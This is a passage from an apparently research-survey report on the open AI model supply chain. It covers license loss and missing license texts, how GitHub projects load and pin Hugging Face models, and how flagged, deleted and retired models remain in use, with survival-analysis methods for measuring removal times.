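The high survival rate of permissive licenses doesn't show that developers respect them, because 90.6% of the licenses in GitHub projects in the 2025 audit were permissive. If developers always ignored the model's license and chose one for their own reasons, about nine in ten permissive licenses would still appear to survive, and most other kinds would appear to vanish. The results fit this explanation well, so most application developers probably choose a license for their own code without thinking about the model's.

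Chains are also an awkward unit to count, because a model produces one for every combination of its datasets and applications. Jewitt and colleagues report that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lists 21 training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications. That makes 34,776 possible chains, equal to 15% of the total. Nine of its datasets have no stated license and three are share-alike, so this one model may noticeably affect every percentage in the study.

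The exact survival rates also vary between studies. In the 2025 audit, 0.4% of AI licenses survived from model to application, a tenth of the later figure, and 25.3% of copyleft licenses did, compared with 39.0% in the later study. The same team produced both studies using similar methods, so their agreement on the general pattern is not independent confirmation.

### Labels without the license text

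Permissive licenses require anyone who redistributes a work to include the license text and keep the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether these were present in 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD license. They used ScanCode to search each repository's license files, notices and README for at least 90% of the license text and for a copyright notice.

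| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full license text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Well-known organizations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven included the license text and named a copyright holder. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 repository is labeled Apache-2.0 but doesn't include the license text. Google's bert-base-uncased includes the text but doesn't name a copyright holder.

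The contrast between 4.2% and 91.9% exaggerates the difference between the two sites. The researchers took a model's license from its metadata but an application's license from its files, so an application with no license text would rarely have counted as permissively licensed. Their wider data, which include other licenses and projects with no license, allow a fairer comparison. The gap there is still very large, with no license file in 93.4% of models and 39.8% of applications.

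The two sites' conventions probably explain most of it. On GitHub, developers expect to find a file named LICENSE in the main folder. On Hugging Face, the uploader enters a license label, and the site doesn't check whether the license text is included.

Missing files are unlikely to explain the low figures for models. Jewitt and colleagues tested their method by scanning every file in 364 model repositories, and found that the method had missed all the licenses in only eight of them.

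They argue that reuse may fall outside the license when its text is missing, which would leave users without permission. That seems too strong in the simplest case, where developers put an Apache-2.0 label on their own model. The label makes their intention fairly clear, and anyone can get the standard text elsewhere. The missing copyright notice is a bigger problem, because only the owner can say whose name belongs in it. The label is least useful when the uploader doesn't own the work.

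When the text and notice were both present, people seldom passed the notice on. Only 16 of 58 models kept the notice from a dataset, and 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications (5.75%) kept the notice from the model. The test looked for the exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase. It also counted applications that download the model without distributing it, which may have no duty to include the notice.

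### Whether a dataset's license binds a model

Many of the conflicts exist only if a dataset's license still applies to a model trained on it, and lawyers disagree about whether it does. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) argues that a model is most likely a derivative work of its training data. A developer who shares a model trained on share-alike works would then have to make the model share-alike too. A company that kept the model private and only sold access to its answers would not. On this view, the Apache-2.0 label in the invented recipe chain is wrong.

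*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about copyleft data but qualifies it with "arguably". *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) goes further and explores the idea that weights are a compressed copy of the training data. If courts accepted this, even generating text with a model could require permission from the data's owners.

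*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), by contrast, says it is unclear whether a trained model is a derivative work. In the United States, a developer can also argue that training is fair use, which needs no license. If that argument succeeds, the dataset's license conditions don't apply. It succeeded for Anthropic in a case about training on books, but failed for ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. The argument may be weaker for datasets made specifically for training, because the developer is then using the work for the purpose its creator intended.

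The dispute over whether dataset licenses bind models affects a large part of the results. Among chains where every license is known, 23.9% lost a license family only between dataset and model, 5.5% only between model and application, and 8.1% at both steps. If dataset licenses don't bind models, only the last two groups still matter, and the share of chains with a relevant loss falls from 37.5% to 13.6%.

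The law is more settled for someone who distributes a copy of a licensed model or program. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licenses. In 2024, for example, a French appeals court ordered the telecom company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL.

### The models nobody can trace

Researchers can follow a license chain only if the uploader names the training data, and few do. In August 2025, 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) listed a training dataset in their metadata, and 29.6% named a parent model. After removing models that had no likes or that no GitHub project used, Jewitt and colleagues had 6,664 left, about 0.3% of the hub.

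Undocumented models could have more license problems or fewer. Developers who list their data may be more careful than average about licenses, or they may have more visible conflicts because they disclose what they used. All four license studies cover only the documented part of the hub, so none gives a reliable rate for Hugging Face as a whole.

Even a complete list of datasets would not reveal every licensing problem, because uploaders choose the labels themselves. The dataset Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, and people shared it with an MIT label although the books' owners had granted no such rights. A program comparing labels would have found no conflict between Books3 and a permissively licensed model. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, after a court held that training on them was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated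 copies was not. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason that judging a dataset's legal risk requires not only reading its license but also tracing where the data came from and who passed it on.

### Legal risk and lost provenance

A wrong license doesn't change what happens when a user loads a model, and a malicious pickle file can come with a correct copy of the Apache license. The direct risks of a wrong license are legal and commercial. A rights holder might demand payment, have the model taken down, or require a company to publish its own work under a share-alike license. These outcomes can be expensive, but they belong in a separate category from security harms such as stolen passwords.

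License errors are useful in security work because they often show where the record of a model's origin is wrong or incomplete. When a derivative of Gemma is labeled Apache-2.0, its uploader either did not read Gemma's terms or did not pass them on, and may have been just as careless about other facts. A missing dataset license often means that nobody recorded who collected the data, which an investigator would want to know after finding planted examples in it.

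Undeclared datasets, like undeclared parents, make it harder to warn the owners of affected models. If an attacker tampered with a popular dataset, researchers could use the hub's metadata to find affected models only among the 7.1% that name any training data and the declared derivatives of those models. The owners of other affected models would have to see the news and remember that they had used the dataset.

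## How software projects load and pin models

A Python project normally lists its packages in a file such as `requirements.txt`, where researchers can easily look them up. Models have no such standard list. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects built around downloaded models and found that 58.9% named their models only in the source code, while 21.2% listed all their models somewhere else, such as a README or a configuration file. Researchers who want to find out which software uses a model therefore have to search the code.

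### Finding models in a project's code

The usual method has three steps:

1. **Search for loading calls.** Researchers go through the documentation of the main libraries and list the functions that load a model. They pair each function with the library it comes from, such as `from_pretrained` with Transformers, and search GitHub for files that contain both.
2. **Parse the file.** A program turns the text into a syntax tree, which separates working code from comments and shows which library each function belongs to.
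3. **Resolve the model's name.** If the name is in quotation marks inside the call, the program copies it. If the call contains a variable, the program looks for the place where the code gave that variable a value. It then checks the name against a list of models on the hub.

Take these three lines:

```python
name = "owner/new-model"
# model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("owner/old-model")
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
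```

A text search would find two loading calls. The parser ignores the second line because it is a comment, and traces `name` in the third line back to `owner/new-model`. If the first line took the name from a command-line argument, nobody could tell from the code which model the program loads.

Jiang and colleagues used this method in 2023 to build PeaTMOSS. They listed 474 loading functions in 27 libraries and searched for them with Sourcegraph, a search engine that covers GitHub projects with at least five stars. They then parsed the files for the most popular libraries and found 28,575 projects that load models. They could match the calls to particular models in 15,129 of these projects (53%), which gave 44,337 links to 2,530 models. These links are the baseline for later work, but they leave out the other 47% of projects.

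The most detailed recent study is *When AI Models Become Dependencies* by Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2025, they searched GitHub for 355 loading functions and found matches in 730,891 files across 239,586 projects.

To check for errors, they read 383 of the matched files and found that 73 (19%) were false positives. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The errors were of four kinds:

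- The loading call was inside a comment.
- The function had the right name but came from an unrelated library. For example, `load()` can open a language model in the spaCy library or an ordinary data file in the json library.
- The file was only an example or a demonstration.
- The file was part of somebody else's package, which the developers had copied into their project.

The PeaTMOSS method already dealt with the first two. Banyongrakkul and colleagues added rules for the others and improved the tracing of variables. On the 383 files, the new version had 52% fewer false positives than the old one and covered 64% more files. It would probably do somewhat worse on new files, because they developed the rules using the same 383.

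Researchers who already have a list of models can search for their names directly. Nguyen and colleagues did this for models that Protect AI had flagged, and found the names in 5,040 GitHub projects. This method finds names in configuration files that a parser would miss, but a project may name a model without loading it.

### From 239,586 projects to 323

Banyongrakkul and colleagues wanted to follow projects over time, so they needed ones with regular releases. They excluded most of the candidates during selection.

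| Stage | GitHub projects left |
|---|---|
| The search finds a loading call | 239,586 |
| The project is mainly in Python, has at least five stars or forks, was active in 2025 and is not a tutorial | 10,260 |
| The parser confirms the call and identifies a Hugging Face model | 4,067 |
| The project has regular releases, including one since January 2025 | 341 |
| The order of its releases is clear | 323 |

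Nearly all of the drop from 239,586 to 4,067 happened at the second stage, which removed small and inactive projects whether or not they used models. The drop therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the matches were wrong.

The third stage gives a better idea of what the parser misses. The 10,260 projects had 56,462 matching files, and the parser identified a model in 15,599 of them. If 19% of the matches were false, about 45,700 files loaded a model, and the parser named the model in only about a third of them. The rest probably took the name from a configuration file, a user's command or a folder on the developer's disk. Counts of how many projects use a given model are therefore probably well below the true number.

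The final 323 projects had more stars, code changes and reported issues than the 4,067 they came from. The results below describe well-maintained software and may be very different for a student's abandoned project.

### How a project's models change

The 323 projects had 4,988 releases. For each release, Banyongrakkul and colleagues recorded which models the code loaded and how many times, then compared the result with the next release. They counted an addition when the number of calls to a model went up, and a removal when it went down. They counted a migration when one model replaced another in the same file and commit, and the developer's notes or code made the intention clear.

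Suppose version 1.0 of a program loads model A in two places and model B in one, and version 1.1 loads A, B and C once each. The change counts as one addition (C) and one removal (a call to A), or as a single migration if the developer replaced that call to A with a call to C.

The study started counting at the release in which each project first used a model, which left 2,814 steps from one release to the next across 310 projects. It also tracked ordinary libraries over the same steps.

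| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Release steps with at least one change | 406 (14.4%) | 1,073 (38.1%) |
| Total changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Migrations | 3.1% | 0.35% |
| Version updates | Not counted | 38.9% |

Models changed in a little over a third as many release steps as libraries did. Part of this gap exists because a typical Python project uses far more libraries than models, so there are more chances for a library to change.

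The last row matters more because version updates are the largest group of library changes, and the researchers had no way to count them for models. Developers often update a library by editing its version number in the requirements file, but a model can get new weights on the hub without any edit to the projects that load it. The 14.4% therefore measures how often developers change their choice of models, and the models may change much more often.

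Projects also tended to accumulate models. The researchers divided each project's history into release lines, because some projects maintain two or more series of versions at once. Of 451 release lines, 217 had at least one change of model. Among these, 85 ended with more models than they started with and 23 with fewer. The median growing line doubled its number of models, while the median for libraries was 29% growth. In 35 of the 85 growing lines, developers added models and never removed or replaced one. Additions were more common late in a line's history, with 22.5% in the last sixth and 8% in the first.

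This pattern is clear among release lines whose models change, but the 85 growing lines are only 19% of the total. The counts also include repeated calls to the same model. Stanza, a set of language tools, had the second-highest number of additions although it appeared in only two release lines. If the growth figures come from the same counts, a project could appear to double its models by loading one model in two places.

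Developers explained their reasons for 328 of the 1,426 changes. The most common reason was to add a new feature (37%), followed by testing (33%). One project added models in several languages to check that its software could split up text in nine African languages. Models like these may never reach the project's users, but they still run on the machines that test the software. The researchers sorted the reasons into 20 categories, none of which was about replacing an unsafe model.

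### What revision pinning does

A project that keeps a model for years has to decide whether to accept the owner's later changes. This line accepts them:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("owner/name")
```

This one, with an invented commit hash, does not:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("owner/name", revision="4f2a9c1e7b3d5860a1c4e8f29b7d306e5a1f8c42")
```

The first line gets the latest version, and the second always requests the same commit. The owner can add new commits, but changing the files in an old one would produce a different hash.

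If a company pins a model in January and an attacker takes over the owner's account in March, the company's servers will keep using the January version. Pinning also protects against legitimate changes by the owner, such as retrained weights that produce different outputs and break the company's software.

The `revision` setting also accepts the name of a branch or a tag. A tag is a label, such as "v1.0", that the owner attaches to a commit and can later move to another. Using a tag is a reasonable way to request a particular version from a trustworthy owner, but it offers little protection if an attacker controls the owner's account.

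Pinning has several limits:

- It doesn't make a model safe. If the January version was already malicious, pinning means that every machine loads the same malicious version.
- It covers one call at a time. Many programs load a model and its tokenizer in separate calls, and a developer may pin the first and forget the second. Custom code from another repository also needs its own setting, as described earlier.
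- It doesn't keep the files available. If the owner deletes the repository, a machine without a saved copy can no longer load the model.

The main drawback of pinning is that the project also misses fixes. If the owner corrects a bug in the model's custom code or replaces a pickle file with safetensors, the project keeps the old files until somebody changes the hash. Somebody has to check the repository for updates now and then, and Yasmin and colleagues note that there is no widely used package manager for models that would help with this.

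For software that many people rely on, pinning is usually still the better choice. It may delay a fix by a week, but it gives developers a chance to review a harmful update before it runs. However, a project that pins a model and then forgets about it may be worse off in the long run than one that automatically loads a careful owner's updates.

### How many projects pin their models

Yasmin and colleagues surveyed how software projects load and pin models. They randomly sampled 650 PeaTMOSS projects with at least 100 stars, drawing separately from those using Hugging Face and those using PyTorch Hub. They then removed tutorials, toolkits and other projects in which a model wasn't part of a working application, which left 401. They examined the code as it stood in February 2024.

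Only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) specified a model version, all of them in the code and none in configuration files or documentation. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 12% figure is about 3 percentage points.

Probably fewer than 12% of projects are fully protected, because the survey counted version tags as well as commit hashes. It also seems to have counted projects as pinned if they pinned only some of their models, and about half of the projects used more than one model.

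However, some of the remaining 88% may be less exposed than they appear. Many projects load image models through torchvision, a PyTorch library that has the download addresses built into its code. A project that fixes its version of torchvision also fixes those addresses, although the survey would find no model version in the project's code. The survey also took samples of almost equal size from the two hubs, although the groups of projects it sampled from differed in size, so 12% isn't an exact estimate for either hub or for both together.

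Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite the 12% figure and report, without giving a number, that pinning was just as rare in their own more recent data. Neither study offers evidence that pinning is becoming more common.

The other evidence comes from code on the hubs. Bandit, one of the scanners that Siddiq and colleagues ran on models with custom code, has a rule (B615) that flags Hugging Face downloads without a pinned revision.

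| Hub | B615 findings | Share of all Bandit findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 3,803 | 4.0% |
| OpenCSG | 983 | 5.2% |
| ModelScope | 466 | 2.3% |

These are findings, and one repository can have many. Bandit found issues in only 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, so at most 7.7% of them can have a B615 finding.

The other 92.3% don't necessarily pin their downloads, since most custom code defines a network and probably has no reason to download anything. Calculating how often authors pin would also require the number of downloads that name a commit, which Bandit doesn't report. The 3,803 findings show that unpinned downloads are common in absolute terms, but they don't provide a rate to compare with the 12% from GitHub.

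They also point to a gap in the protection that pinning offers. The code that Bandit flagged is in the model's repository, not in the user's project. Even if a user pins a model to a commit, the model's own code could download the latest version of a second model. The pin has no effect on that download, which the user would discover only by reading the code.

### Models that change under the same name

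Pinning matters partly because owners can change a model's weights without leaving any sign on its repository page. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied how owners label versions of 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files were not reflected in the model's name or documentation.

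Some of these changes are harmless. Adding a safetensors copy of a pickle file changes the weight files but normally doesn't change the model's answers. Training software can also upload new weights every few hours until training ends, so a few repositories could account for many of the changes. The 40.87% is a share of changes, and the share of models that changed this way could be much lower.

Ordinary software has a widely accepted system for numbering versions. In version 2.3.1, the major number (2) goes up when a change may break programs that use the software, the minor number (3) when features are added, and the last number (1) when small problems are fixed. Hugging Face has no such rule. Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 different patterns in model names, and only 6.64% of models had explicit version information. Where owners distinguished major versions from minor ones, the researchers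 found no significant difference in the kinds of changes the two contained, so users can't rely on the number to judge whether an update is safe to accept.

Models that people build into software are labeled with a version somewhat more often. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found some sign of a version in the names of 86 (15.9%) of the 539 models in the projects they followed.

A version number in a model's name is also different from a revision. The "v2" in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is part of the repository's address, and a later version would normally get a separate repository, but the owner can change the files in the v2 repository at any time. A developer who loads such a model may wrongly believe that its files are fixed.

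Many developers also keep a model in two places, with the training code on GitHub and the finished weights on Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models, covering 904 Hugging Face repositories. Matching activity on Hugging Face came an average of 15.82 days after activity on GitHub. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, work on the two sites overlapped little, and developers often kept updating one site but not the other.

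One example is an Indonesian version of BERT. Its owner created the Hugging Face repository on June 23, 2020, and left it unchanged until September 22. During July and August, the owner updated the GitHub copy several times, correcting model names, changing the base model in the code and adding a training script. Only a few of these updates later appeared on Hugging Face, and some of the information there stayed out of date.

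The study compared when people made changes on each site but did not trace individual changes from one to the other, so the 15.82 days does not measure how long a security fix takes to reach users. A fix may arrive the same day or never. Many changes to training code also don't need to appear on Hugging Face, because they don't affect weights the developer has already released.

The mismatch still matters to anyone deciding whether to pin. A project that follows the latest version on Hugging Face gets whatever the owner last uploaded there, which may lack a fix already made on GitHub. A developer who reads the GitHub code before trusting a model may not be reading the files their program will download. To know what a pinned model contains, they have to inspect the files at the pinned commit on Hugging Face.

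## How long flagged, outdated and deleted models stay in use

A project may keep using a model after a scanner has flagged it, its author has released a better one, or it has even disappeared from the hub. Researchers have traced flagged models to other people's software, but have hardly measured how long they stay there.

### Four events and what outlives them

| Event | Who acts | What changes on the hub |
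|---|---|---|
| Flagging | A scanner | The hub or a security database shows a warning, and downloads still work |
| Deprecation | The author | The model card recommends another model, and downloads still work |
| Deletion | The author | The repository disappears, and new downloads fail |
| Removal | The hub | The hub deletes the repository or blocks access to it, and new downloads fail |

Flagging, replacing or deleting a model on a hub doesn't affect copies elsewhere. A server that has loaded a model once can often keep running its saved copy for years after the original is removed. A container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, may also include the weights. Models derived from the original have their own repositories and weights, so they stay online when it is removed.

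People also re-upload deleted models. After changing its policy, Civitai, a site for image-generation models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that some users then uploaded theirs to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". A search by name would not find these copies, but a file's hash can identify an exact copy under any name. University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had a list of the deleted files' hashes.

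Code that names a deleted model usually fails, but it can also load a malicious replacement. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that when a person or organization deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker who does this can recreate the old address and put a malicious model there. Any program that still loads the model by name alone would then get the attacker's version. A program that pins a commit hash would get an error instead, because the new repository has no such commit.

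### Where 16,977 flagged models turned up

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published the most thorough attempt to follow flagged models beyond the hub. They traced the 16,977 models that were in Protect AI's public database in January 2026 along four routes. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and checked whether the matching projects also published software packages. On Hugging Face, they used metadata to find derivatives and searched the code of Spaces, the small web applications that the site hosts.

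| Route | Flagged models found there | Share of the 16,977 | What they led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 | 22.1% | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 | 0.4% | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Derivatives | 136 | 0.8% | 419 derivatives |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 3.9% | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images. The applications had 10,837 likes between them, so some had a real audience.

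Four models are the parents of 206 of the 419 derivatives in the table: YOLO11 with 100, BARTBana_v5 with 50, the medical model medalpaca-7b with 32, and the text classifier distilbert-student with 24. All 419 had only 22,963 downloads in total, and more than half of those were for derivatives of distilbert-student. The count of derivatives leaves out those with no declared parent.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked the parents of flagged models. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 (1.5%) had one that was also flagged. Inheritance therefore explains few of the flags, unless scanners missed flaws in many of the parents. The problem probably arose more often when somebody saved the new model in an unsafe format.

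### One model on all four routes

The classifier distilbert-student labels text as positive or negative and has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 mentions of it in 449 GitHub projects, including Spark NLP, a well-known language-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating office work. Five projects that name it publish container images. The model also has 24 derivatives and 82 hosted applications.

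Only four of the 24 derivatives had switched to safetensors, and the others still used the parent's .bin format. Hugging Face had not scanned most of them, and several of those it had scanned carried warnings about pickle imports. Some of the applications load the model directly, so code in the pickle file could run on Hugging Face's servers.

The Activepieces example is weaker than it looks. The file that names the model is written in TypeScript, which cannot run a Python pickle file by itself, so the plugin probably sends text to a server that runs the model. If so, the container images contain the model's name but not its weights, and a malicious weight file would not reach the machines of people who install them.

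The flag on distilbert-student does not establish that anyone planted harmful code in it, although Nguyen and colleagues refer in one passage to "confirmed malicious artifacts". The example does show how hard it would be to warn people about planted code, because the 449 projects, 24 derivatives and 82 applications have different owners, and no hub or security company keeps a list of them.

### How projects load flagged models

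To see what developers do with these models, Nguyen and colleagues took the Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 projects. They turned each file into a graph of how values move through the code and which conditions control it. A program then searched the graphs for the most common structures around the model's name. The results fell into four patterns:

- **Direct use.** The name is inside the call that downloads or loads the model. The most common structure of this kind occurred 121 times in code using Transformers.
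- **Local propagation.** The code stores the name in a variable and passes the variable to the loading call.
- **Method propagation.** The name passes through a function that the developer wrote, so somebody reading the final call can't see which model it loads.
- **Condition-guarded propagation.** The code loads the model only in some circumstances, for example when there is no saved copy on the disk.

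None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. The conditions in the last group determined which model to load or whether to download it, but did not test whether it was safe.

However, the method made such checks hard to find. The search kept only the 50 most frequent structures for each library, so it would miss a precaution that few developers take. The researchers had also removed text values other than the model's name, including any commit hash used to pin a revision. Such checks are probably rare anyway, since few projects pin their models, but this search can't show that they are absent.

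Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether the code loaded each model in a way that could trigger the problem it was flagged for. They found 554 relevant loading calls and judged 553 of them vulnerable.

| Type of call | Number |
|---|---|
| Functions they classed as having no safeguard, such as `pipeline` and `YOLO` | 272 |
| Functions with a safeguard that the developer left out or turned off | 261 |
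| Keras calls that did not set `safe_mode` | 16 |
| TensorFlow calls that loaded an unsafe SavedModel | 4 |

The near-perfect score mostly reflects a strict definition of "vulnerable". A Transformers call counted as vulnerable if it did not set `use_safetensors=True`, and a PyTorch call if it did not mention `weights_only`. The defaults described earlier give some protection in both cases, so many of the 553 calls could be harmless on an up-to-date machine. The clearest cases are calls where a developer deliberately turned off a protection, such as the 48 that set the trust flag to True.

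### How many projects are exposed

The figure of 5,040 projects overstates how many run an unsafe file. The manual checks described earlier showed that most flags are false alarms. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 projects, is Hugging Face's tiny test model. Only 817 of the 5,040 projects (16%) mentioned a flagged model in a Python file that was not a test. The rest may have named one in a test, in another programming language or in a plain list of models.

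The same figure could also undercount the projects that depend on flagged models, because the search missed private code and model names that a program assembles while running. Nguyen and colleagues did not run the projects, so they describe their results as potential exposure rather than evidence of attacks.

The study also lacks a comparison group, which would help explain the 22.1%. If 22% of equally popular unflagged models also appear on GitHub, developers are ignoring the flags or never see them. If 40% do, the flags may be deterring many people. The study also lacks dates showing when projects used the models. A developer may have added a model in 2023 and abandoned the project before Protect AI flagged anything, yet the study would count that project the same as one that added the model last month. It can therefore show how widely flagged models have spread, but not how long developers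 keep them after the warning.

### How quickly models disappear

Hugging Face can act quickly when somebody reports a malicious model. The fake Qwen2 model that gave an outsider remote control went online on March 27, 2026. Ali and Case detected it three days later, and Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report. Ali and Case also found a fake Llama model three hours after its upload, and Hugging Face blocked access to it after they disclosed it.

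These cases are weak evidence about malicious models that nobody reports. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on model hubs, found a Hugging Face application with a year-old backdoor that let outsiders run commands on the application's server over the web.

Ordinary deletions are also hard to count. Ajibode and colleagues listed 52,227 language models in March 2024. When they later checked the whole list, 95 repositories (0.2%) returned a "not found" error. The owners may have deleted them, renamed them or made them private. The paper does not give the time between the two checks, so the yearly rate is uncertain. It would be about 0.7% if the gap was three months and 0.2% if it was a year.

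Applications seem to disappear much faster. *Your Space is My Zone* recorded 5,069 deletions on Hugging Face between April 16 and May 15, 2025. That is equivalent to about 0.5% of the 938,602 applications in the study in a month, or about 6% a year if the rate held steady. Many applications are short-lived demonstrations, so the rate for models could be quite different.

Other websites may keep displaying an application after its owner deletes it. The same study found nine sites that embedded deleted applications whose web addresses an attacker could take over. Each address joins the owner's and application's names with a hyphen, so an application called "chat" owned by "red-fox" gets the same address as one called "fox-chat" owned by "red".

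There appears to be no public figure for how long Hugging Face takes to remove models across its hub. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, does report the median number of hours it takes to respond to notices about content. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that GitHub processed 2,661 copyright takedown notices in 2025, which affected 47,228 projects. These counts don't show how long the material stayed online, but even a count of removals would be useful for model hubs.

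Researchers sometimes discard evidence that deleted models are still in use. Wang and colleagues collected model names from GitHub projects and dropped those that no longer matched a model on Hugging Face. This made sense in a study of licenses, but some of the dropped names probably belonged to deleted models. A researcher who kept them could count the projects that still request a deleted model.

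### How to measure removal time

A researcher could start from a full list of the hub, such as the one Wu and colleagues collected in February 2026, and check it again at regular intervals. Collecting the list takes few enough requests that daily checks are practical. A study of flagged models would also need the date of each flag.

The measured time depends on the starting point. Time from upload to removal measures how long users could download a harmful model. Time from flag to removal measures how quickly the hub responds to its scanners, and time from report to removal measures how quickly it responds to reports from people. The fake Qwen2 model was removed within two days of being reported, but it had already been online for three days before anyone detected it.

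Models that are still online when the study ends cause a further problem. Their removal times are unknown, but leaving them out makes removal look faster than it is. Suppose a researcher follows ten flagged models, some of which received their flags shortly before the study ended:

| Model | Days observed after the flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Removed |
| B | 4 | Removed |
| C | 5 | Still online |
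| D | 10 | Removed |
| E | 12 | Still online |
| F | 20 | Removed |
| G, H, I and J | 30 each | Still online |

Four of the ten flagged models were removed, after an average of nine days. That average leaves out the six models still on the hub, so it does not measure how long flagged models usually stay up.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the incomplete cases too. Its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, works out the share of models still online after *t* days:

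*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

The formula has one factor for each day up to *t* on which a removal happened. For each of those days, *n*ᵢ is the number of models still online and under observation, and *d*ᵢ is the number removed that day. Model C counts in *n*ᵢ until day 5 but is never counted as a removal.

| Day | Online and under observation | Removed | Estimated share still online |
|---|---|---|---|
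| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 55% |

An estimated 55% of flagged models are still online after 30 days, so the median removal time is more than 30 days, not nine. Counting the six models that were online at their last check would give 60%, which is slightly too high because C and E had less time to be removed. The estimate assumes that recently flagged models are otherwise like the older ones, so it would be wrong if the hub had just begun removing models faster.

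Infrequent checks can make removal look slower than it is, because the models that disappear fastest never get into the data.

The researcher also has to distinguish removals by the hub from deletions by authors. If authors had deleted A and B themselves, the hub would have removed only two of the ten models. Both cases produce the same "not found" error, so a reliable study would need Hugging Face to publish why each model disappeared.

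### Old models without an end date

Most authors never formally retire a model. Ajibode and colleagues found that many put a new version in a separate repository, and the old one stays online. Researchers have to guess which models their owners have abandoned. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño and Franch (2023) estimated the maintenance status of more than 380,000 models from several attributes. Any such estimate is uncertain because a model unchanged for three years may be abandoned or finished.

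Old models can stay in use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measures each language model's retention, which is its scientific use in 2025 as a percentage of its use in its peak year. Among models released before 2022, the ten with the highest retention were all base models, which others adapt for their own purposes.

Other models stay on the hub but no longer work as documented. In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) tested 5,444 models with above-average downloads that Transformers officially supports. They ran the example code from Hugging Face's documentation with a recent version of the library. On average across tasks, 69.3% of the models ran. Installing missing packages raised this to 88%, and an AI agent that repaired the code for individual models raised it to 97.3%.

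Missing packages therefore explain about three-fifths of the failures, and few of the models were beyond repair. The test doesn't show whether the others had stopped working or had never run with the standard code. To find out, a researcher could retest the failed models with the version of Transformers that was current when their owners uploaded them. The averages also give every task equal weight, regardless of how many models it has.

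A model that fails to load can still be dangerous. A malicious pickle file can run its code before loading fails, and the user sees only an error message. A user trying to fix the error may also install an older version of PyTorch, in which the restricted loader is not on by default.

### Hosted models with retirement dates

Companies such as OpenAI also offer hosted models, which run on the companies' own servers. Customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights, so they can't keep using a model after the company shuts it down.

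In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced a retired model and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. The search found 3,933 matching changes for models that had shut down by the time of the study. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and found that only 62% were real replacements. After adjusting for these errors, Kim estimated that 82% of replacements came after the shutdown.

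| Company | Minimum notice it promises | Replacements made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | 89% |
| OpenAI | Six months for most models, as little as two weeks for previews | 66% |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for most models, two weeks for previews | 64% |

Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the link could still be due to chance. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and only about 13% of replacements were late. It gave six months' notice for one of its image-reading models, and 97% of replacements were late. But moving away from the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which gave developers another reason to plan ahead.

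A late replacement also doesn't always mean something broke. The two checkers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to working software, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. In a few projects the failure was easy to miss. For example, one dog-breed identification app kept returning "Golden Retriever" because its code hid the error.

Kim's sample contains only projects that eventually replaced the model, so it has the same problem as the example of the ten flagged models. It leaves out projects that still call a retired model, and any replacement they make will be late. Including them would raise the 82%.

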